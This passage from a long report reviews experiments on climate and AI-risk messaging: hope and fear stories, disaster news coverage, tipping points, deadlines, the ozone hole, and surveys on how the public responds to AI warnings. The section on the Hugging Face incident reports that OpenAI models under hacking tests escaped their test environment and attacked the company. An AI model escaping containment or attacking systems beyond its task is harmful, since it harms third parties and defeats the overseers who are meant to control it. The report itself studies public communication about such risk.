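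People who watched the animation felt more hopeful and donated an average of 47p, compared with 39p in the control group. The written story did not increase donations. But the overall test across the story formats was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the animation did not clearly outperform the written version, so the evidence for video is tentative. The animation did not change support for climate policy. The plain factual text raised it from 4.45 to 4.78 on a seven-point scale, even though it left readers much sadder and guiltier.

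Two other studies found that stirring people's feelings did not lead them to do more. In *Hope or fear*, 142 children listened to hopeful or frightening passages from Hannah Gold's novel *The Last Bear*, and their intention to help the climate fell slightly in both groups. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) gave American parents a personalised letter about the climate their family would face. The letter increased their empathic concern but not their action. The megastudy version may have done better because participants wrote a letter instead of reading one.

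These findings don't support a simple rule about hope and fear. Fear increased sharing and, among American fiction readers, intentions to act, but it reduced policy support among doubters and did not increase tree planting. There is better evidence for the narrower advice to give people a credible example of others succeeding and something specific to do.

### What the experiments imply for the three views

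The experiments partly support Nixon, because stories and vivid messages make people more worried and more convinced, at least for a while. The link to action is much weaker, which counts against the idea that a lack of stories is the main obstacle.

Nixon could fairly answer that these experiments test the wrong readers. *Silent Spring* needed to reach enough journalists, scientists and legislators to start an argument about pesticides, even if the average American behaved no differently a fortnight later. An experiment that averages thousands of people's responses to a story would record almost nothing if the story transformed ten of them, even if those ten went on to found a movement.

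The results best fit the third view, which predicts a gap between what people believe and what they do. It also predicts that messages about collective efficacy will help, as they did in the American megastudy. But some versions of the view fit better than others. Reducing psychological distance produced the largest gain in belief but reduced tree planting, which agrees with van Valkengoed and colleagues' conclusion that distance is a poor guide to action. Examples of successful collective action, one of the 11 messages in the 63-country experiment, raised support for climate policy but not the number of trees planted. Perhaps people who have just read that only joint action matters see little point in searching for numbers on their own.

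Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about each other has worked less well. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports an experiment in several countries that told believers in climate change how many of their compatriots agreed with them. This made them very slightly more willing to speak up, by about 0.05 standard deviations, but no more willing to change how they lived. A similar correction in the 63-country experiment had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing. If people hold back because they feel alone, telling them what percentage of others agree is evidently not enough to change that.

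Davies's explanation, that officials discount what affected people say, remains untested. Goldwert and colleagues delivered thousands of letters to Congress, but their experiment did not examine whether anyone there read them.

The experiments also provide little evidence about shifting baselines. Their messages described present dangers or imagined futures, and none was designed to show people a long record of how things used to be. Someone can accept that the world is warming and still have forgotten what winters were like, so high belief in climate change doesn't rule out a shifted baseline. The frozen lake experiments did present a long record, but they measured only how serious people thought the change was. Researchers could combine the two methods by showing one group 80 years of lake ice records and another a description of the same loss, then inviting both to write to their representatives.

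## Does a slow harm need an event, a threshold or a deadline?

In the experiments on messages and stories, researchers decided when people would think about climate change. Outside an experiment, a slow harm has to compete for attention with the day's other news. Many campaigners suspect that gradual harm will be ignored without a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. If there is no such event, they can point to a threshold the world is about to cross or a date by which it must act. All three tie a slow process to a particular moment, which sometimes misrepresents it.

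### How many deaths it takes to make the evening news

Before Nixon published his book, the economists Eisensee and Strömberg had tested whether the news favours sudden disasters. Their paper, *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They searched an archive of American network news for stories about each disaster, from two days before it began to forty days after. They then estimated how many people each type of disaster would have to kill to have the same chance of coverage, holding constant the country, year, month and number of people affected.

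| Disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed to match one volcano death |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The figure for food shortages is much less precise than it looks. In the model, every tenfold rise in deaths adds about 14 percentage points to the chance of coverage. At the same death toll, a volcano is 64 points more likely to be covered than a food shortage, so closing the gap takes about 4.6 tenfold rises, or roughly 39,000 times as many deaths. A small error in the gap becomes a huge error in the ratio. If the gap were 54 points, the ratio would be about 7,500, and if it were 74 points, about 200,000. The data include only 38 food shortages, and the networks seem to have covered just one of them. It is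 safe to conclude that a food shortage needs far more deaths than an eruption to get on television, but the size of the ratio is very uncertain.

Speed is only part of the explanation. Cold waves arrive within days, yet the networks neglected them even more than droughts. Andrew Natsios, who later ran the US government's aid agency, wrote that wars and famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on" than earthquakes, which suggests that coverage also depends on how dramatic a disaster looks. Location also matters, since an African disaster needed 45 times as many deaths as a European one of the same type to get the same coverage. This gives some support to Nixon's view that the media overlook poor victims. The data end in 2002, before people could easily publish pictures of their own disasters.

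### Whether coverage brings help

Severe disasters attract both reporters and aid, so simply comparing covered and uncovered disasters would exaggerate the effect of coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg avoided this problem by looking at what else was in the news. They used the dates of the Olympic Games and the number of minutes the networks gave to their top three stories each day. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, the top three took up an average of sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour programme. Unrelated news like this doesn't change how severe a disaster is, so if disasters in busy news periods receive less relief, the lack of coverage is the likely reason.

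A disaster during the Olympics was about five percentage points less likely to make the news and six points less likely to get American relief. It needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day. For disasters that editors would cover only in a quiet week, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 points, with a standard error of about 25 points. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because a government will respond to the worst disasters and ignore the smallest whether or not they are covered.

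The results changed little in two tests of whether busy news periods distract officials as well as editors. The Olympic effect was just as strong without the four most politically charged Games, and the estimated effect of coverage was similar without the busiest third of each year's news.

In the same data, the United States gave relief in 30% of droughts and 21% of earthquakes, although television ignored nearly all the droughts. The droughts were much larger on average, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that officials can respond to slow harm without a news story to prompt them. The Ethiopian famine of the mid-1980s was a focusing event that became a huge television story, and it helped lead the US aid agency to set up an early warning system. The system turned data on rainfall, harvests and food prices into regular alerts, which made later focusing events less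 necessary.

### Connecting one flood to a century of warming

Climate scientists can use the attention a disaster gets by estimating how much human-caused climate change altered its odds or strength, a method called event attribution. Researchers first define the extreme event, for instance as the heaviest one-day rainfall in a region. They then use weather records and climate models to estimate how often such an event would happen in today's climate and in one without human-caused warming.

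In July 2021, floods killed more than 180 people in Germany and dozens more in Belgium. World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists, reported the next month that any given place in the wider region could now expect a day of such heavy rain about once in 400 years. The group estimated that warming had made such rain between 1.2 and 9 times more likely, and between 3% and 19% heavier. Without warming, the same rain would have come between once in 480 years and once in 3,600 years. The range is wide because extreme local rain is rare and hard to model. Campaigners who say climate change caused the flood leave out part of this result, as do opponents who say there have always been floods.

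Telling people about attribution changes what they believe, but not much else. *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather* (Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 10,813 people in India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some read a paragraph about heatwaves and floods, then a sentence saying scientists had found that climate change made one or the other at least three times (or, equivalently, 200%) more likely in 2023. The control group read about cheetahs. The messages raised by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points the share of people who thought climate change had made that year's extreme weather much more likely.

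The paragraph alone, with no mention of climate change, had an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for the best messages. So the sentence on attribution accounts for a little over half of their effect. Support for government action rose by just 0.03 standard deviations, and only after the messages about heatwaves. Only 3.2% of participants clicked a link they were offered to learn about extreme weather in their own region, and no message increased that share.

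Event attribution also needs an event to start from, so it is little help with slow changes such as wells turning salty.

### Whether living through a disaster changes minds

The evidence is mixed at best that the people closest to a disaster become more concerned about its cause, as they should if focusing events work as campaigners hope. Xia, Ye and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change perception*, found that unusual temperatures and general experience of hazards were associated with greater awareness of climate change, while other kinds of event had little or no effect. The correlations were stronger in studies that relied on people's own reports of their experience than in studies based on what had actually happened to them. This may be because people already worried about the climate are more likely to remember a wet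 week as extreme weather.

In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (2025), Cologna, Meiler and colleagues avoided that problem by modelling the share of each country's population exposed to extreme weather in recent decades. They compared this with the views of 71,922 people in 68 countries. For five of seven types of extreme weather, exposure did not predict support for climate policy. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires and lower in those with more exposure to heavy rain, but both patterns disappeared once the researchers controlled for land area and national levels of belief in climate change.

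People who blamed climate change for their country's extreme weather supported climate policy more, but this doesn't show that explaining the link would raise support. People who already favour climate policy may be quicker to blame climate change for extreme weather, and when Thomas-Walters and colleagues explained the link, policy support hardly moved. Cologna and colleagues measured exposure by country rather than by person, so they could not tell whether someone whose own house had flooded felt differently.

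*Come Rain or Shine* (Sansone, 2026), a British working paper, uses a household survey that interviews people throughout the year, so chance largely determines who is interviewed just after a spell of extreme heat. The heat raised concern about climate change by about 3%, and the effect faded within two to three months. The paper also compares the same people's answers about six years apart. Concern rose overall, but it rose about two points less, on a 100-point scale, among those who had experienced the most unusual heat.

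The effect was strongest among homeowners and people who were more concerned at the outset. Sansone suspects that people with a lot to lose play down the danger to ease their anxiety. A shifting baseline could explain part of the result, since Moore and colleagues found that Americans stop remarking on unusual weather within a few years, but it alone would not explain why the effect was strongest in these groups.

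Votes seem to respond even less than opinions. The German floods came about ten weeks before a federal election. *Natural Disasters and Green Party Support* found in about 600,000 survey responses that even severe local flooding had little to no effect on how important people thought climate change was or on whether they voted Green. The country as a whole reacted, but that reaction faded within weeks, according to JOP Blog's *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*. Incumbents who promised money for rebuilding benefited. Voters favored relief over prevention, as American voters did in Healy and Malhotra's data.

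Focusing events are still useful, though perhaps mostly because they give a short opening to people who already have a remedy prepared. A campaign that starts drafting its bill when a flood begins will probably have lost its audience by the time the bill is ready.

### The argument over tipping points

A threshold can let people point to a specific moment in a slow harm before it arrives. In climate science, a tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. For example, meltwater from Greenland could disrupt the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north, and temperatures in northern Europe might then plunge, according to Grist. Scientists who adopted the term in the 2000s wanted to convey that damage might not stay in proportion to warming, and that policy should rule out any path that clearly risked crossing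 a tipping point.

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, think the term "tipping point" does more harm than good. They point out that it covers very different processes. Ice sheet loss reinforces itself and is irreversible, but it is slow on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice appears on many lists of tipping points, although it shrinks roughly in line with warming and could recover. A review put the threshold for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming, with low confidence. In at least one climate model, the circulation collapses in some runs and survives in others under identical emissions, so there may be no single threshold.

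They also doubt that tipping points can serve as focusing events, because people would struggle to recognise one while it was happening. A coastal flood is more likely to get a city to plan for melting ice sheets than news that an ice sheet has passed a point of no return. A recent case lends this some support. In October 2025 a report led by Tim Lenton, one of the scientists who brought the term "tipping point" into climate research, said that warm-water coral reefs were already passing theirs. Its central estimate for the threshold was 1.2°C of warming, which the world had reached several years before. Some coral scientists disputed the claim. If the report is right, hardly anyone noticed when the world crossed one of the best-known climate thresholds.

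Lenton and his colleagues can reply that the danger is real whether or not it makes a good news story. A risk of sudden, irreversible loss at an unknown temperature is a strong reason to cut emissions, and a smooth line on a chart would hide it. Avoiding the term "tipping point" could therefore lead people to underestimate that risk. Kopp and colleagues agree that the risks deserve study, but they would prefer to call them "potential surprises" and to say in each case whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying.

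There is little direct evidence on how the public responds to warnings about tipping points. Kopp and colleagues cite a British survey that found people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and were more doubtful that society could respond to them. They also cite an experiment that gave some people a linear forecast of climate change and others a forecast with tipping points. The two groups did not differ in how controllable they thought climate change was or in their beliefs about efficacy. That counts against both the hope that tipping points motivate people and the fear that they make people give up. Kopp and colleagues present their warning about "doomism" as a hypothesis for others to test.

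A laboratory experiment published in 2012 suggests why a vague threshold might fail to motivate people. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of people contribute money to avoid a shared loss. Most groups raised enough when players knew exactly how much was needed, but when the required amount could lie anywhere in a wide range, cooperation collapsed and the groups nearly always suffered the loss. Players who know the target can see that holding back might cause the loss for everyone, but if they don't know it, giving a little less never seems decisive. Real climate thresholds are uncertain, which may be why people keep treating 1.5°C as if it were a known one.

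### Where "12 years" came from

Governments chose 1.5°C of warming as a goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement, but it is not a known point at which the climate changes abruptly. In October 2018 the UN's climate science panel reported that the world would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years later, if warming continued at the same rate. Headline writers took the lower number and wrote that the world had 12 years to prevent catastrophe.

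Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace how the deadline came about. In 1992, negotiators promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Experts later expressed that danger as a temperature limit, then converted the limit into a budget of carbon dioxide the world could still emit, and the budget into the time left before it ran out. Each step made the danger easier to picture. The last one produced countdown clocks, which suggest that disaster will strike when the time runs out, although most of the damage will probably come gradually or intermittently.

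Their main worry is how governments and the public will respond as a deadline approaches and passes. A government under pressure can cut emissions, but it can also seek an extension or redefine success to allow temperatures to overshoot and come back down later. It could also try solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight but leave the carbon dioxide in the air. If the date passes without an obvious disaster, people may stop believing the scientists.

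At least one climate deadline has already passed. In 2017 "Three years to safeguard our climate", an essay in *Nature* by six prominent figures in climate science and policy, warned that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020. When the deadline arrived, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked, "Now what?" Emissions dipped during the pandemic and then rose to new records, and campaigners moved on to later dates.

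It is unclear whether this damaged anyone's credibility. The research on false alarms that Kopp and colleagues cite concerns weather warnings, where people find out within hours whether the forecaster was right. Few members of the public would have remembered in 2020 what a 2017 essay in *Nature* said. A deadline as famous as 2030 could do more damage, because more people would remember it.

Deadlines also have advantages. Asayama and colleagues concede that the 12-year figure may have increased the sense of urgency, citing the youth climate movement as evidence. The timing only partly fits, because Greta Thunberg began her school strike two months before the panel's report. But the strikes grew much larger in the months after it, and "12 years" was one of their slogans. The year 2030 also had a sounder basis than the headlines suggested. The same report found that emissions would have to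 fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot.

The year 2030 could mean the date by which governments must act, or the date when the planet passes a point of no return. The first meaning is accurate and lets people hold a government to account. The European Court of Human Rights could fault Switzerland for missing its 2020 target because the target had a date, and the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the goal states had agreed on. Kopp and colleagues accept that precise targets make useful milestones, as long as nobody mistakes them for physical limits. But the geographer Mike Hulme, who worked on the 2019 critique, wants advocates to give up deadlines altogether. He told Grist that people care about how climate change affects their lives, not about thermometer readings.

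### What the ozone hole image did

Governments did stop the depletion of the ozone layer, which was a slow, invisible harm. The "ozone hole" gave it both an image and a threshold, so the image shouldn't get all the credit.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so its loss would cause skin cancers decades later. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, but many Americans stopped buying spray cans within a few years, and in 1978 the US government banned most aerosols containing CFCs. Pump sprays and other propellants were cheap and already on sale.

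The ozone hole came later, in May 1985, when three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley had fallen by more than a third. NASA's satellite maps soon showed the thinning as a patch larger than the United States. The patch is called a hole, although some ozone remains in it. Scientists draw its edge at 220 Dobson units, a measure of the ozone overhead, because observers had found no lower values over Antarctica before 1979. This edge makes the hole a yes/no marker, and a fairly sound one, because it is based on the historical record and not on what would look most alarming.

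Governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer two months before the Halley results appeared, so they were already working on the problem before they saw the image of the hole. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's influence on the talks. But it was in the newspapers throughout the negotiations, which probably made it harder for reluctant governments to refuse. Its effect is easier to see after the treaty was signed. In March 1988 a panel of scientists confirmed the link to CFCs, and less than two weeks later DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, said it would stop producing them. By 1990 governments had agreed to a full phase-out.

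DuPont could afford to stop making CFCs. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's supply, and DuPont, the largest of them, expected to sell the substitutes. A ban that applied to every competitor at once could even be good for business. But the substitutes still had to be developed. DuPont had largely dropped its research on new refrigerants around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked possible. Political pressure helped to produce the substitutes, which then made stronger rules affordable.

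Methyl bromide, which farmers used to kill pests in soil, also destroys ozone, and its history helps to separate the effect of the image from that of the economics. The same governments negotiated its phase-out under the same treaty, with the same ozone hole in the news, but its users were scattered across many farms and no single substitute worked as well for every crop. Rich countries ended nearly all their CFC production by 1996. They were supposed to give up methyl bromide by 2005, yet Californian strawberry growers kept using it under exemptions until 2016.

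The 1978 aerosol ban shows that governments could act without the image of the ozone hole when substitutes were cheap. They were slow to act on methyl bromide, which had poor substitutes, even with the image. The hole probably did the most to bring in more countries and tighten the targets. Fossil fuels are more like methyl bromide than spray cans, but have far more producers and users. Most oil companies also do not expect to earn as much from whatever replaces oil.

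The image has also persisted after the decisions that dealt with the hole's cause. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level in about 2066, and the hole will keep opening every spring until the ozone recovers.

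## What tests of messages about AI risk have found

Researchers have begun to test warnings about AI much as others have tested climate messages, but on fewer people and with less attention to what those people do afterwards. Most of the tests cover either a dramatic catastrophe, such as human extinction, or harms already in the news, such as job losses. Gradual disempowerment is neither, so the tests are only indirect evidence of how people would react to warnings about it.

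### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Some critics of the AI industry worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They registered their predictions in advance. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. A control group read no headlines.

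Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Those in the second rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the third rated all three. Participants consistently rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of predictions, and those below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

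| Rating | Experiment | Change from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
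| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the only sign of distraction in the table. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them about every harm instead of one chosen at random. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe also became slightly more worried about present harms. The control group read nothing, so some of that increase may have come from reading anything about AI.

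The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as concluding that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A regulator with twelve inspectors, for example, has to decide where to send them, even if newspaper readers can worry about both kinds of risk.

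### What longer warnings do

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 US residents several pages to read, a larger exposure than five headlines, and asked for their views before and after. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, such as by writing that a model "thinks", changes what people believe about it, and they found little or no effect. But 97 of the participants read a packet of published articles about catastrophic risk, which the researchers called "Doomsday", and it changed those readers' views substantially. The claims a text makes about AI therefore seem to matter more than whether it makes AI sound human, at least after one sitting.

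A live event had a similar effect on a very different audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Soares gave the talk, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something comparable rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. The median overstates the change because people chose from wide bands such as 40–60%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people did not change their answer.

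The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and some people may have felt they should give a higher number after hearing the speaker. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a pilot in which 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of reading. Asking people whether a text has made them more concerned encourages them to say yes, so this is weaker evidence than comparing their answers from before and after reading.

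These results show that, as in the climate research, a message can raise concern at once. But none of the researchers followed up with their participants weeks later, by which time the effects of climate stories had faded.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Campaigners need to know which concern would get people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which work on public campaigns or policy. They have practical experience of the problem, but also an interest in showing that mobilisation can work.

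Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score. Each respondent answered 15 questions and saw each message three or four times on average.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The three messages about children varied least in performance. Existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, it was the lowest theme in every demographic group, but in the results section it ranked last or second-last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

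The ranking cannot show that warnings of extinction fail to persuade anyone. Suppose one respondent would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages, and another would ignore them all. If they preferred the same messages, their answers would be identical. The study had no control group and required no action from respondents. People may also misjudge which messages would influence them, just as neither scientists nor the public could predict which climate messages would affect tree planting.

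Three messages per theme is also very few. In the mental health theme, one message described a chatbot therapist that left a user unsure what was real, and it did badly enough to bring the theme's average below zero. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Messages by a different writer might have led to a somewhat different ranking.

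Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about existential risk do badly partly because people push away reminders of death and have no personal experience to connect the risk to. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The first explanation fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since catastrophe headlines made participants see AI as more dangerous. The second is more plausible, because a reader might well believe that AI could end humanity and still pick the message about her son's job.

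Their search data also suggest that people respond to particular victims. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent scientists and company heads signed a statement on the subject in 2023. Searches about AI and suicide rose sharply in August 2025, when the press reported the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Searches can reflect curiosity as much as concern, and Trippenbach and colleagues warn that increased searching need not lead to lasting action. Still, Nixon would expect this contrast between a harm with an identifiable victim and one without.

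### Bringing the threat closer

Menon and Zhang tested whether telling people that automation is near makes them want the government to do more about it. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the test involved 2,440 American adults. Those who read about the rapid development of models such as ChatGPT expected automation somewhat sooner and became modestly more concerned about unemployment, but their policy preferences hardly changed. This result is close to what van Valkengoed and colleagues found for the climate, and it suggests that distance is not the main problem.

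An experiment on other topics suggests that the result may depend on how much people already know. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote a story about their own lives with help from an AI system that had some information about them. Some imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training, and others imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. Writing their own story made both problems feel closer than reading an expert's story did, and by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations).

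Support for policy rose less evenly, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. The comparison story for science funding was about a child cured of cancer rather than a missing specialist. Compared with people who used the same system to write about something unrelated, the gain for science funding was 0.10 and not statistically significant. For both subjects, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew little about the issue beforehand, much as newcomers at Harvard changed their minds most.

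Perhaps people have already heard so much about AI and jobs that one more text doesn't change their politics. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, 53% feared that AI could cost someone in their household a job, according to *Over Half of Americans Fear AI Job Loss as Public Anxiety Rises*. Gradual disempowerment is much less familiar, so a good explanation of it might have more effect, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

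### Why "dumber" failed

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests of messages with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, focus group participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) names no client and omits the number of participants and their scores, so readers have to rely on the firm's interpretation.

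In July testing, the claim that AI is making people dumber was not very persuasive, because participants who used AI did not think it was making *them* dumber. They were more willing to believe that it was making children dumber, much as Americans expect global warming to harm later generations more than themselves.

Loss of skill may be especially easy to deny. A translator who lets a machine write every first draft still delivers good translations, and may not find out what she can no longer do until the machine is unavailable. Her baseline has shifted, and she has more reason than anyone else not to notice the loss.

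In August, Engagious replaced this claim with the argument that AI is "dehumanizing", which did much better, particularly with liberals. Listeners can agree that the technology is at fault without admitting that they have got worse at anything. But "dehumanizing" is also vague enough that one person might have been thinking of a call centre with no staff and another of a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot, so their approval does not show that they shared a concern.

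Focus groups are good for finding out why an argument fails. Few researchers would have guessed from a survey score that people were exempting themselves. But the participants are not a random sample, they hear one another's opinions, and they are paid to listen, so Engagious' results cannot show what share of the public would agree, or whether anyone would still agree a week later.

### The Hugging Face incident

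Engagious gained a real example between the two rounds of focus groups, when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had contacted the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but many people called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it was "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

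Engagious' July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script used the story of Hugging Face instead, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants who might have dismissed warnings of future risks as scaremongering now had an actual case to consider, and many were horrified.

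The August script differed in other ways. It included the "dehumanizing" argument and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which prompted people to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious therefore cannot be sure how much of the improvement came from the incident. The old messengers may also have contributed to the weaker earlier results. In September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

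Most participants had not heard of the incident before the session, although OpenAI had disclosed it about three weeks before the August groups began. It had therefore not worked as a focusing event for them. A break-in at a company most people have never heard of gives television crews little to film, and the participants found the incident persuasive only after someone explained it.

Polls show little sign of a sudden change in opinion, though they aren't designed to isolate the effect of one event. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before the incident. That steady figure doesn't rule out an effect, because someone could be frightened by a rogue model and still find AI useful at work. *Most Americans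 think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the incident changed anyone's mind.

The Hugging Face incident is also difficult to use as an explanation of gradual disempowerment. It is evidence that AI systems can escape control and attack a real target, but in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, people lose influence even if every system follows its instructions. Someone who learns about AI risk from the incident could reasonably conclude that the danger ends once companies build better containment, much as a viewer of *Gasland* could conclude that the danger was fire.

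### Whether concern about jobs extends to lost influence

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about present harms will lead to protection against larger ones. They compare AI with the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became a single political cause. Anger about chatbots' effects on children could bring safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They concede that a campaign could instead end with age limits for chatbots, after which the public loses interest.

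Even a successful campaign of this kind might do little about gradual disempowerment. Safety tests check for dangerous behavior, and a system that does an accountant's work cheaply and well would pass. People lose influence as such systems replace large numbers of accountants, clerks and soldiers, and no test of a single product would measure that total.

Jobs are a closer match, because people's wages give them much of their influence over the economy. But wanting to keep one's income is different from wanting to keep that influence, since a monthly government payment could replace the income without restoring any influence. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

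Some people already describe something like a loss of influence. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents saw technological change as something that happens *to* them. Focus group members from the Tech-Positive Urbanites, the foundation's name for a group of keen AI users, talked about AI as part of a wider loss of control. In another group, the World Guardians, 54% worried about AI making decisions in politics. The foundation chose both groups because they were unusually concerned and politically active, so they are a promising audience but not representative of the public as a whole.

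One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about present harms from AI and then rated existential ones, so the data could help show whether concern spreads from present harms to larger ones. Their article discusses only the opposite direction, from existential harms to present ones. Even if the data showed that concern about present harms spreads, they would show it spreading to extinction, not to loss of influence.

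None of these studies tested a message about people gradually losing influence, compared a gradual AI harm with a sudden one, or followed the same people for weeks. The Harvard survey came closest in its wording, with a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". But because the question combined both outcomes, an answer of 70% could come from someone who expected AI to kill everyone or from someone who expected people to live comfortably but without power.

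An experiment could separate the two explanations by describing the same final loss of influence to all participants, but telling half that a sudden takeover caused it and the other half that thirty years of ordinary business decisions did. If the second group thought the outcome less bad than the first group did, the missing attacker would probably be the problem. If they thought it just as bad but were less willing to write to a representative, both then and a month later, they would more likely be unsure whom to blame or what to ask for.

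## Is gradual AI erosion the same kind of harm as slow climate damage?

Nobody has yet tested a message about people gradually losing influence to AI, so anyone writing one has to borrow from research on climate communication. That only makes sense if the two harms are alike in the ways that matter. Several writers think they are, and some have adopted Nixon's term "slow violence".

### Teo on slow violence to human rights

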